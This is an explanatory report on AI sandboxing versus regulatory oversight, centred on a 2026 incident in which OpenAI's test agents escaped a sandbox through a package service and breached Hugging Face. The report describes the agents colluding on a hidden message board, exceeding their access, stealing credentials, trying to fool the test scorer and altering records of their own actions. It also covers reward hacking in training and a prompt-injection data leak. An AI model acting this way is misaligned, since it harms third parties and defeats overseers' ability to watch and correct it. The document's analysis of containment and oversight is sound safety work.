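# Whether sandboxed testing can replace regulatory oversight of frontier AI

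## What do "sandbox" and "regulatory oversight" mean in frontier AI testing?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, whether or not its developer has released it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. They usually run the riskier tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can reach, to keep it from affecting real systems. Regulatory oversight is supervision by a public authority with legal powers over the company. The question of whether sandboxed testing can replace regulatory oversight became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

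### Why developers test with the safeguards off

Developers run these tests because their own safety measures depend on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the practice among the Forum's members, who include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company publishes a framework with capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses one. For cyber attacks, the thresholds have converged on whether a model can give substantial help to an attacker with little expertise and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human direction. OpenAI's highest level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

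A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In cyber security, it often tests an agent, which is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The tester may set a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the agent must solve a security puzzle or break into a prepared machine, or may put the agent on a cyber range, which imitates a whole network. Developers give the agent real hacking tools because without them the test would underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model.

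Safeguards distort the measurement in the same direction. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others, but the model keeps the underlying ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of openly available models, including Meta's Llama 3 series, measures "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying how often a model complies with dangerous requests by how accurate it is. On biological questions, most of the original models scored below 0.05. When the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose steeply while accuracy held steady, and scores increased with model size. For example, a hypothetical model that would answer 60 of 100 such questions correctly but agrees to answer only 5 scores 0.03. Without the refusals, it scores 0.6. The models in the study are well behind today's frontier models, but the same calculation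 applies to any model whose safeguards work mainly by refusal.

Developers often run cyber evaluations before they apply any safety measures, repeat them with the safeguards on, and test again close to release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls a test without safeguards a "maximal capability evaluation" and says its purpose is to find the upper limit of a harmful ability in order to decide which safeguards the model needs. Such testing is widely seen as necessary. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must test both before and after they add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the intention not to underestimate a model's full capabilities as a feature that developers' policies share. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit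 to using state-of-the-art methods that minimise such underestimates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The tester takes a model near the height of its abilities, weakens its refusals, gives it hacking tools and tells it to attack something. The test is meant to find out whether the model can break into well-defended systems, but a model capable of that may also be able to break out of the sandbox, which is itself a computer system. OpenAI (2026) explained after the July incident that it had left its production classifiers off to estimate the models' maximal cyber capability. The test caused harm while working as intended, with its safeguards set as such tests require. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) made the broader point that some of the highest-risk behaviour can emerge during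 pre-release testing itself.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had made a broader version of the argument eighteen months earlier. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that most product testing protects the buyer, as a crash test does, and so can wait until just before the sale. But a powerful model can hurt people who never use it, even while it is officially unreleased, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which the rules demand strong security long before deployment. It called testing before release likely necessary, but objected that existing frameworks treated an unreleased model as safe.

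Developers use their models inside the company before release, a practice known as internal deployment. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced offensive cyber abilities, available internally at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

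### The technical sandbox

Computer security had sandboxes long before AI developers needed them. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes their original purpose as running software from a doubtful source, such as a game by an unknown developer, with little risk to the rest of the machine. Security researchers also used them to watch how suspicious programs behaved. Janus, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, intercepted a program's requests to the operating system, checked each one against a written policy, and either allowed it or returned an error. Java confined programs downloaded from the web inside a simulated computer, and browsers and phones got sandboxes too. Krzyzanowski concludes from Java that building a sandbox "seems deceptively simple", citing over twenty years of bugs. Most of the programs run in these earlier sandboxes did only what their programmers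 had written, whereas an AI agent can try one thing, read the error message and try another.

For AI the idea has grown beyond confinement. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, define an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing an AI system under bounded risk, with explicit mechanisms for four functions. Isolation limits what the system can reach. Monitoring measures what it does during the run. Intervention allows a person or an automatic rule to halt or restrict it. Evidence capture preserves the logs, settings and software versions from which a reviewer can later reconstruct what happened. The three researchers, who work at Fujitsu, write the whole apparatus as

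S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

In a hacking test, U would be the agent and E the imitation network it attacks. B is the boundary between that network and everything else. C is the range of tasks and conditions that the tester can vary, M the monitoring, I the means of stopping the run, and A the archive of evidence. R is the residual risk, meaning what may still go wrong or cross the boundary despite the controls. A developer who fully describes a sandbox in this sense therefore has to say what risk remains.

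Companies often use "sandbox" more narrowly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, and that restrict which code it can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world. This description covers isolation but not whether anyone is watching, how fast they could stop a run, or what records would survive. These functions can fail separately. A test network with no known route to the internet may still produce alerts that nobody reads, and a closely monitored one may keep such poor logs that investigators cannot tell what the model touched. The term "containment failure" covers only failures of the boundary, in which a model under test reaches systems that the tester meant to keep from it because of a flaw, a wrong setting or a design choice.

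### The regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a legal programme, not a piece of software. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* says there is no universally accepted definition. Generally, though, a regulator lets a company try out a new product under supervision for a limited time, and often relaxes or waives some rules during the trial. In the United Kingdom, for instance, financial firms test AI products under supervision that helps prevent harm to consumers, such as biased scoring. The EU's AI Act provides for similar schemes and describes each as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" (quoted in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026).

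The British financial sandbox and OpenAI's virtual computers have little in common except the name. OpenAI's sandbox constrains a program, while the British scheme constrains a firm. A company can build a sandbox like OpenAI's without telling any official. Tests in a financial sandbox can involve real customers in real conditions, and the software does not have to be isolated from the internet. Some programmes combine the two by offering firms a supervised place to run their tests, but even there the supervision is separate from the computing environment.

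Confusing technical and regulatory sandboxes leads to false comfort. Someone who hears that a company tested a model "in a sandbox" may suppose that a regulator was involved. A company that has taken part in a regulatory sandbox may let people believe that its product passed a technical examination, which Singh and colleagues list as the characteristic failure of regulatory sandboxes. In discussions of frontier testing, "sandbox" alone nearly always means the technical barrier.

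### Regulatory oversight

Regulatory oversight means that an authority can act without the company's consent. It can set requirements, gain access, compel reports, stop an activity and penalise a breach. The AI Act gives the European Commission several of these powers over general-purpose models. *Article 91* lets the Commission request documents and information from a developer. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model directly, with independent experts if needed and with access that can extend to source code. *Article 93* lets it request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That last power applies to models on the market, so an authority may have strong powers over a product but much weaker ones over the tests that came before it.

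A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models or investigates incidents, usually by agreement with the developer. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined how the models had behaved and published their own report. Independent review of the evidence is a real improvement on a company examining itself. But an evaluator working by agreement sees only what the agreement covers, and it cannot order a company to halt its tests or fine it for running them badly. Incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority or the public that something went wrong, may be required by law or voluntary.

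The idea of a regulator for frontier models is much newer than the sandbox. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed proposal before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is deployed, and models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release. In response, they proposed a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply.

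The proposal describes three levels of compliance measures, from weakest to strongest. The first is voluntary certification, which Anderljung and colleagues judged useful but probably insufficient. The second is a supervisory authority that can request information, inspect sites, require audits and accident reports, publish the names of offenders, fine them and shut them out of the market. The third is a licence, which the group would reserve for the highest-risk activities and which might apply to developing a model as well as to deploying it widely. Licensing development is the part most relevant to testing. The group noted that American law already regulates some research before there is any product. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspection.

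The same paper also describes the drawbacks of regulation. Rules written too early could entrench bad practices, heavy ones could slow safety research, and a regulator without enough expertise could be captured by the companies it supervises. These objections remain serious. Any proposal for an authority to inspect sandboxes needs to address the risk of capture in particular, because the people who understand frontier sandboxes best mostly work for the developers.

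### The claim in its strong and weak forms

In its strong form, the claim that sandboxing can replace oversight says that good containment makes outside oversight of testing unnecessary. The argument is that the public has an interest in a test only to the extent that the test can hurt somebody, and a good sandbox keeps the test's effects inside, so an authority has nothing to supervise. This assumes that the containment holds against the model being tested, that the developer's word is good enough evidence that it does, and that escape is the only danger that matters. METR's list gives reason to doubt the last assumption, because a boundary around an agent's actions does little to stop an employee from misusing the model or a thief from copying it.

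Few people defend the strong form outright, but it fairly describes how much of frontier testing has been governed. In the July case, OpenAI chose the evaluation, decided which safeguards to leave off and ran the sandbox. When the sandbox failed, the company reviewed the events with advisers it had engaged, under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee. Developers also control the thresholds used to interpret such tests. Several depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about what those words mean. Nobody had to argue for excluding outsiders, because companies built the tests before authorities had a settled role in them.

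In the weak form, containment is one safeguard among several, and oversight should check it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published after the July incident by CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes roughly this position. It recommends containment and network controls for evaluations, along with recurring independent evaluation, incident reporting and audit logs. This position is much easier to accept, partly because it leaves so much open. CSIS would have government agencies impose the evaluation and reporting requirements on the developers they buy from, which gives the state a customer's leverage. An agency can take its business elsewhere, but that gives it no power over a developer that does not want the contract, and a model still under test may have no customers at all.

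## What can a sandbox guarantee, and under what conditions?

A sandbox can guarantee that a program will not do certain things, provided that the parts enforcing the limits work as intended. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on training agents that work through typed commands, states such a guarantee exactly. Slightly simplified, it reads:

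writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ V, net(P) = ∅, time(P) ≤ T.

P is the program the agent runs, along with every other program it starts. P can write only inside a working folder W, and can read only W and a set V of read-only locations. It has no network connection and must finish within time T. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files and hardware, enforces the file rules. A separate watchdog process ends the session when the time runs out.

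The four conditions leave much out, including limits on memory and safeguards against the agent misusing a file it is allowed to read. They also depend on the kernel, so a program that exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel can break all four at once. These problems are not unique to AI. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) treats agent sandboxing as a case of the "confinement problem", whose requirements computer scientists formalised half a century ago.

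### The boundary and the threat

Singh and colleagues make such conditions explicit for a whole test with the model S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The robot's controller (U) works in a simulated warehouse with a real gripper (E), within a separated network and a guarded work area (B), while the experimenter varies object positions and delays (C). The residual risk (R) includes contact with people, which the simulation leaves out, and untested combinations of delays.

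A result from this test stand holds for that controller, behind that boundary, under the conditions the experimenter tried. Singh and colleagues therefore want every claim to state that, in sandbox S, under assumptions Λ, with interventions I and measurement procedure M, system U satisfied property P over the tests actually run, with uncertainty Q. Λ includes assumptions about which attacks the tests covered, what the monitors could not observe and how much harm a run could do.

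A claim that fits this form might be that a given agent, with a given set of tools, made no connection outside the test network in 5,000 runs of 40 hacking tasks, according to a monitor that the agent could not alter. This claim is much narrower than "the sandbox is secure", which does not fit the form, but a reviewer can check it and see what would overturn it.

Singh and colleagues add a rule for how much a claim D can bear. The reviewer grades each kind of evidence that the claim needs as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the lowest grade caps the claim:

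L(D) = min e(d), over every necessary kind of evidence d.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to agents tested on imitation websites. Such tests are well documented and other researchers can repeat them, but they provide no evidence about containment when an agent holds real accounts. The claim that the agent can safely use real accounts therefore gets the grade "absent", however well the agent did on the imitations. For containment, a "strong" grade requires a tested boundary and means of intervention. They acknowledge that even strong grades throughout do not yield a probability of safety.

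### Seven layers and a scale of strength

The boundary B is really several barriers. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, which George Fahmy published in March 2026, divides them into seven layers:

- Compute isolation separates the agent's programs from the machine that hosts them.
- Resource limits cap processor time, memory and disk space.
- The filesystem boundary determines which files the agent can read, change or delete.
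- The network boundary determines what it can communicate with.
- Credential management keeps passwords and access keys away from it.
- Action governance restricts what it may do with the access it has.
- Observability covers the logs and other records of what it did.

Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for how hard its enforcement is to get around. The differences between scores are clear at the network layer. In the table below, a proxy is an intermediary that forwards traffic.

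| Score | Kind of enforcement | Example at the network layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent has full network access |
| 1 | Cooperative: the program can ignore the rule | A setting asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but an operator can reconfigure | The system sends all traffic through a proxy |
| 3 | The kernel, under rules that nobody can loosen during the session | The kernel blocks addresses that are not on a list |
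| 4 | Structural: the resource does not exist inside the sandbox | The machine has no network device |

A sandbox that scores high on one layer of protection can still score low on another. In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, Fahmy gives E2B, a commercial cloud sandbox, a 4 for compute isolation because each agent gets a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. E2B gets only a 1 for credentials because the agent can read them. Fahmy calls the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, "a false sense of security". An agent in such a machine can send out a password in a single request without escaping the machine.

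Where a control runs also matters, because an agent that breaks out of its virtual machine gets past every control inside it, while a log kept elsewhere survives. *Airlock* (2026) describes OpenShell, an Nvidia system in which a supervisor program runs outside the sandbox. The supervisor holds the credentials, checks each connection the agent requests and opens the permitted ones itself. A small program inside the sandbox passes on the agent's requests and limits its access to files. An outer fence blocks every network path except the one to the supervisor, so an agent that defeated the inner program would still have to get past the fence.

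Action governance is the hardest layer to enforce with a barrier. The industry coalition CoSAI describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox can enforce the limit on services, but it can't determine whose reservation the agent should act on. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a system in which a separate program checks each proposed action before it runs. The sandbox has no network connection, but when the program approves a request to an outside address, the software around the agent sends it from outside the sandbox, as designed. A developer could truthfully report both that the agent ran without network access and that it sent data to the internet.

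Fahmy recommends stacking products and taking the best score at each layer. But whether the stack stops a particular threat depends on the lowest score among the layers that threat involves. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2, according to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder. This is close to Singh and colleagues' weakest-link rule. Taking the best score also assumes that the added product creates no new vulnerability in the first, which nobody can tell from the scores.

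The scores warrant some caution. Sessionize, a directory of conference speakers, lists Fahmy as founder and chief executive of Stakpak, and the 26 products he has scored include Stakpak's own Warden. Fahmy marks the taxonomy as awaiting community review, and TechRadar's author notes that nearly all the scores come from documentation, not hands-on testing. When TechRadar's author tried to score the OpenAI sandbox that failed in July, he found that the public accounts left out most of what he needed. He also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown, and that a system can score well on logs even if days pass before anybody notices an alarm.

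More basically, the scale ranks types of mechanism, not how likely each is to contain a particular agent. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who set GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, against an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded such machines cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because they expose too much to attack. The small virtual machines that Fahmy scores highest expose less, but a score of 4 doesn't guarantee that they will contain the next model.

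Hard barriers are still worth having because the alternatives, user approval and the model's own defences, are less reliable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of its permission requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving the agent instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 trials. The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access could have stopped the agent.

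### Isolation and realism

The safest test machine has no network, no real credentials and no connection to anything that matters. Many of the tests described earlier cannot run on it. An agent attacking an imitation company may need to download software libraries, look up documentation or use services that behave like real ones. Testers can copy some of this into the sandbox beforehand, but they have to anticipate what the agent will need. If the agent fails because a library is missing, it will look less dangerous than it is.

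Singh and colleagues describe the same problem as a series of stages. An offline benchmark consists of fixed questions and can do little harm. A simulation lets the system act and see the results, but the simulated world contains errors. Connecting the software that will be deployed reveals faults that the simulation hid, but risks a leak into a real network. A supervised field trial gives the most realistic evidence and can hurt people directly. At each step the tester gives up a protective assumption, and Singh and colleagues want the tester to say which one and add controls to compensate.

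Anthropic's products show the same trade-off outside testing. In the company's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code can do little damage there, but its usefulness is limited because it has no access to the user's files and no lasting workspace. The coding agent works on the user's own machine because it would be of little use without the files and tools there. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, the consultancy Thoughtworks' guide to a popular open-source agent, describes sandboxing as choosing where to draw the line between what an agent may access and what its owner can bear to lose.

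The usual compromise is to let the agent connect only to a list of approved destinations. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this restriction as mandatory, along with blocking changes to files outside the agent's workspace. But the agent can still do anything that an approved destination allows. An outside researcher reported a flaw of this kind to Anthropic in Cowork, its agent for office work, which must connect to Anthropic's servers to function. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It has since changed the filter to check whose account a request belongs to.

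Tighter isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. Cowork's first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and corporate customers found that their security software could not monitor activity there. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not equivalent to live monitoring. Live monitoring matters more in a dangerous test than in an office, because the tester needs to see an attack on the sandbox's boundary early enough to stop it.

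### Shared services and unknown flaws

Suppose a tester blocks every outside connection except one, to a service that supplies software packages. The sandbox then guarantees that nothing leaves it except requests for packages, but only if the service does what its makers intended and nothing more. If a flaw in the service lets the agent run commands on it, the agent may be able to use the service's own connections, which the tester never meant to grant.

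Testers cannot list flaws that have not been found. With ordinary software this is often tolerable, because an unknown flaw may sit unused for years. In a hacking test, though, the agent U may know more about the weaknesses of the boundary B than the tester does. Anthropic's experience suggests checking custom-built components first, because the widely used isolation tools in its products held up and the part that failed was the network filter it had written itself.

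Sharing a component makes barriers less reliable, because one flaw in it can affect them all. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and fail independently, they fail together once in a million. If both also rely on a service that fails once in 10,000 attempts, they fail together at least that often, and the second barrier loses most of its added protection. The same problem arises when a thousand sandboxes fetch packages through one server.

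The cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University discusses this weakness in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). His main example is an OpenAI case in which agents were permitted to reach outside their sandboxes only through a package service. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and also used it as a message board for dividing up work. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Green explains that agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave one another instructions in the shared package store, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did.

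Even if each of those sandboxes had been sound by itself, the agents would still have influenced one another. Green sees this as having the two parts of a computer worm, a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message to the next one. He says both parts would also be present if the test runs were instead personal assistants deployed by different people, and the package store were email, Slack and shared documents.

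The shared store was arguably a design mistake, and a tester can fix it by giving every run its own copy. This works well in a test environment, though it takes a lot of resources. It does not help with Green's personal assistants, because people want those assistants to read and send messages. Sandboxing each assistant separately leaves the channel between them open by design.

### What a clean record proves

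Developers run these tests in large numbers, so they can count failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to the company report that Willison quotes. That is about 1 run in 23,500. If every run has the same chance p of failing, and no run affects another, then the chance of at least one failure in n runs is

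1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At Anthropic's rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of producing at least one failure, and a million runs would produce about 43. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only six failures. On the same assumptions, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000.

A developer that has seen no failures in n test runs can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. The usual method is to find the failure rate p at which n clean runs would have had only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, p is very close to 3/n. After 300 clean runs the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and a developer needs about three million clean runs to support a rate below one in a million. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* states that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandbox so far. A statement like this supports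 a limit on the failure rate only when it comes with the number of runs.

The monitors must also catch every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n and the developer needs six million runs without an alarm. Anthropic found its six runs only when it reviewed its logs after OpenAI's disclosure, months after some of the runs had taken place.

These calculations assume that runs fail independently, but Anthropic's did not. The six runs made up three incidents, and four of the runs affected the same organisation. All six resulted from one misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner about whether the test environment had internet access. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate to 1 in 47,000 and lowers the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%. Counting causes leaves only one event, which is too few to estimate a rate.

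Suppose, for example, that a developer tests in batches of 10,000 runs, and all the runs in a batch share one configuration. One batch in a hundred has a wrong setting, and 43 runs in that batch escape the sandbox. The average escape rate is still about 1 in 23,500, but the chance of any escape in a given batch is 1%, instead of the 35% it would be if runs failed independently. Three million clean runs are also much weaker evidence, because they amount to only 300 clean batches. By the same 3/n rule, the share of batches with a wrong setting could still be as high as 1%.

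A new model creates a more serious problem for the calculation. The failure rate depends on both the model and the sandbox, so a million clean runs with last year's model provide little evidence about a successor that can find a flaw its predecessor missed. Once it finds one, it may escape in most of the runs where it tries. Agents that leave one another instructions, as in Green's account, directly violate the assumption of independence, because one agent's discovery raises the chance that the next will succeed.

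The developer could measure the new rate by running the new model, but the sandbox has to make those same runs safe. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) face the same difficulty in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, where they propose that agent products display their "sandbox health", including any sign of a leak. They leave open how to test a sandbox's robustness without risking a breach, and warn that a poor measure could make a broken sandbox look healthy.

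As long as OpenAI keeps the design of its sandbox private, outsiders cannot check which boundary it was supposed to enforce, or against what. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens finds it understandable that the company might not want to publish a detailed description, because it could help an attacker. But he also cites an old principle of computer security, that more people looking at a system will find more of its faults.

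## How did OpenAI's test sandbox fail in 2026, and who noticed?

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the July incident, with a timeline of what its agents had done since the spring. The failure took about two months to develop. People inside the company saw signs of it in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, all before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag, as proof. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through Artifactory, the package service in Green's example, which OpenAI hosted on its own network.

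The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, and a research model of similar size that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. METR and Redwood Research published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the research model.

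### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble started during training on May 8, when OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents, but it could not open them without internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent on a different task left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through Artifactory. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet.

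Around that time, an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were on the internet when they should not have been. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the message board existed or what the communication between agents meant.

Meanwhile OpenAI was training the research model in the same environment. After the incident, it reviewed the training records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more over one training run, especially when their intended tools did not work. This probing sometimes earned them a reward. One agent, told to recreate a program without seeing it, got hold of the original, copied it and received credit for a correct answer. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data, rose sharply. The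 Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls the training result the most uncomfortable finding in the report. The training result makes the May sighting look more serious than a single broken rule, because the team had seen a type of behaviour that OpenAI's own training was probably strengthening.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but the staff may have taken the scanning for a normal part of a hacking test.

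The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with other signs that the agents controlled the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route to administrator rights and built a fresh copy. As a side effect, this wiped the message board. OpenAI told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. By then OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

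### From the restart to the disclosure

The repair held for less than two days. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's event log, an agent reached an outside website at 00:06 on July 8. The agents escaped through additional, previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

That evening an agent set up a new message board, and within three hours 53 agents were posting on it. On July 9 agents took control of an application that a customer was running on the servers of Modal, a cloud company. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The attack on Hugging Face's own systems began early on July 11. Over the next two days, OpenAI reports, its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four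 private code repositories. They went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Part of the attack seems to have ended by accident. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the agents' runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack on Hugging Face, so this cannot have been a response to it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

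Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. A language model that sorts the company's security alarms helped detect it. To reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, Hugging Face's staff first turned to commercial frontier models, but safeguards blocked them because the requests were full of attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines. They still did not know whose model had attacked them. OpenAI had switched off its safeguards for the attacking model.

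OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alarm came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials on its internal systems, not the intrusion at Hugging Face. The agents had turned back to those internal systems, and at 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm.

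Responders discovered the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, when they found its credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. It had learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

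OpenAI wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did so on July 19, but by then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems and told the public. OpenAI's alarm was triggered by a separate attack on OpenAI, not by the one on Hugging Face. Without that separate attack, OpenAI might have learned what had happened only when Hugging Face traced the address.

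### What the agents were after

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board between July 8 and July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, most of them soon after they came across it.

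The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and estimate that the agents in them produced well over 95% of the board's traffic. This was too much text for the researchers to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The rough size of the group is therefore more certain than any account of what the agents wanted.

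Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set, because the flaw they had to use could not lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are like this, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

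(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The pattern is hard to explain unless agents went to the board because they were stuck, though a task that no model has solved may still have a solution. The agent that founded the board had already concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join when they were allowed more reasoning, and it had allowed some of them far more than its customers can buy.

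When OpenAI announced the incident in July, it explained the motive as cheating in the ordinary sense: the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But their instructions warned that they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw, and from reading the ExploitGym paper they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for this. They had the right answer and no acceptable way of having got it. Hugging Face might hold records of other agents' attempts, or details of the scorer, from which they could learn how to fool it. (Some also altered the records of their own actions for the same purpose.)

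The evidence for this motive is good but imperfect. An AI classifier reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's first explanation may be right for a sizeable minority of agents.

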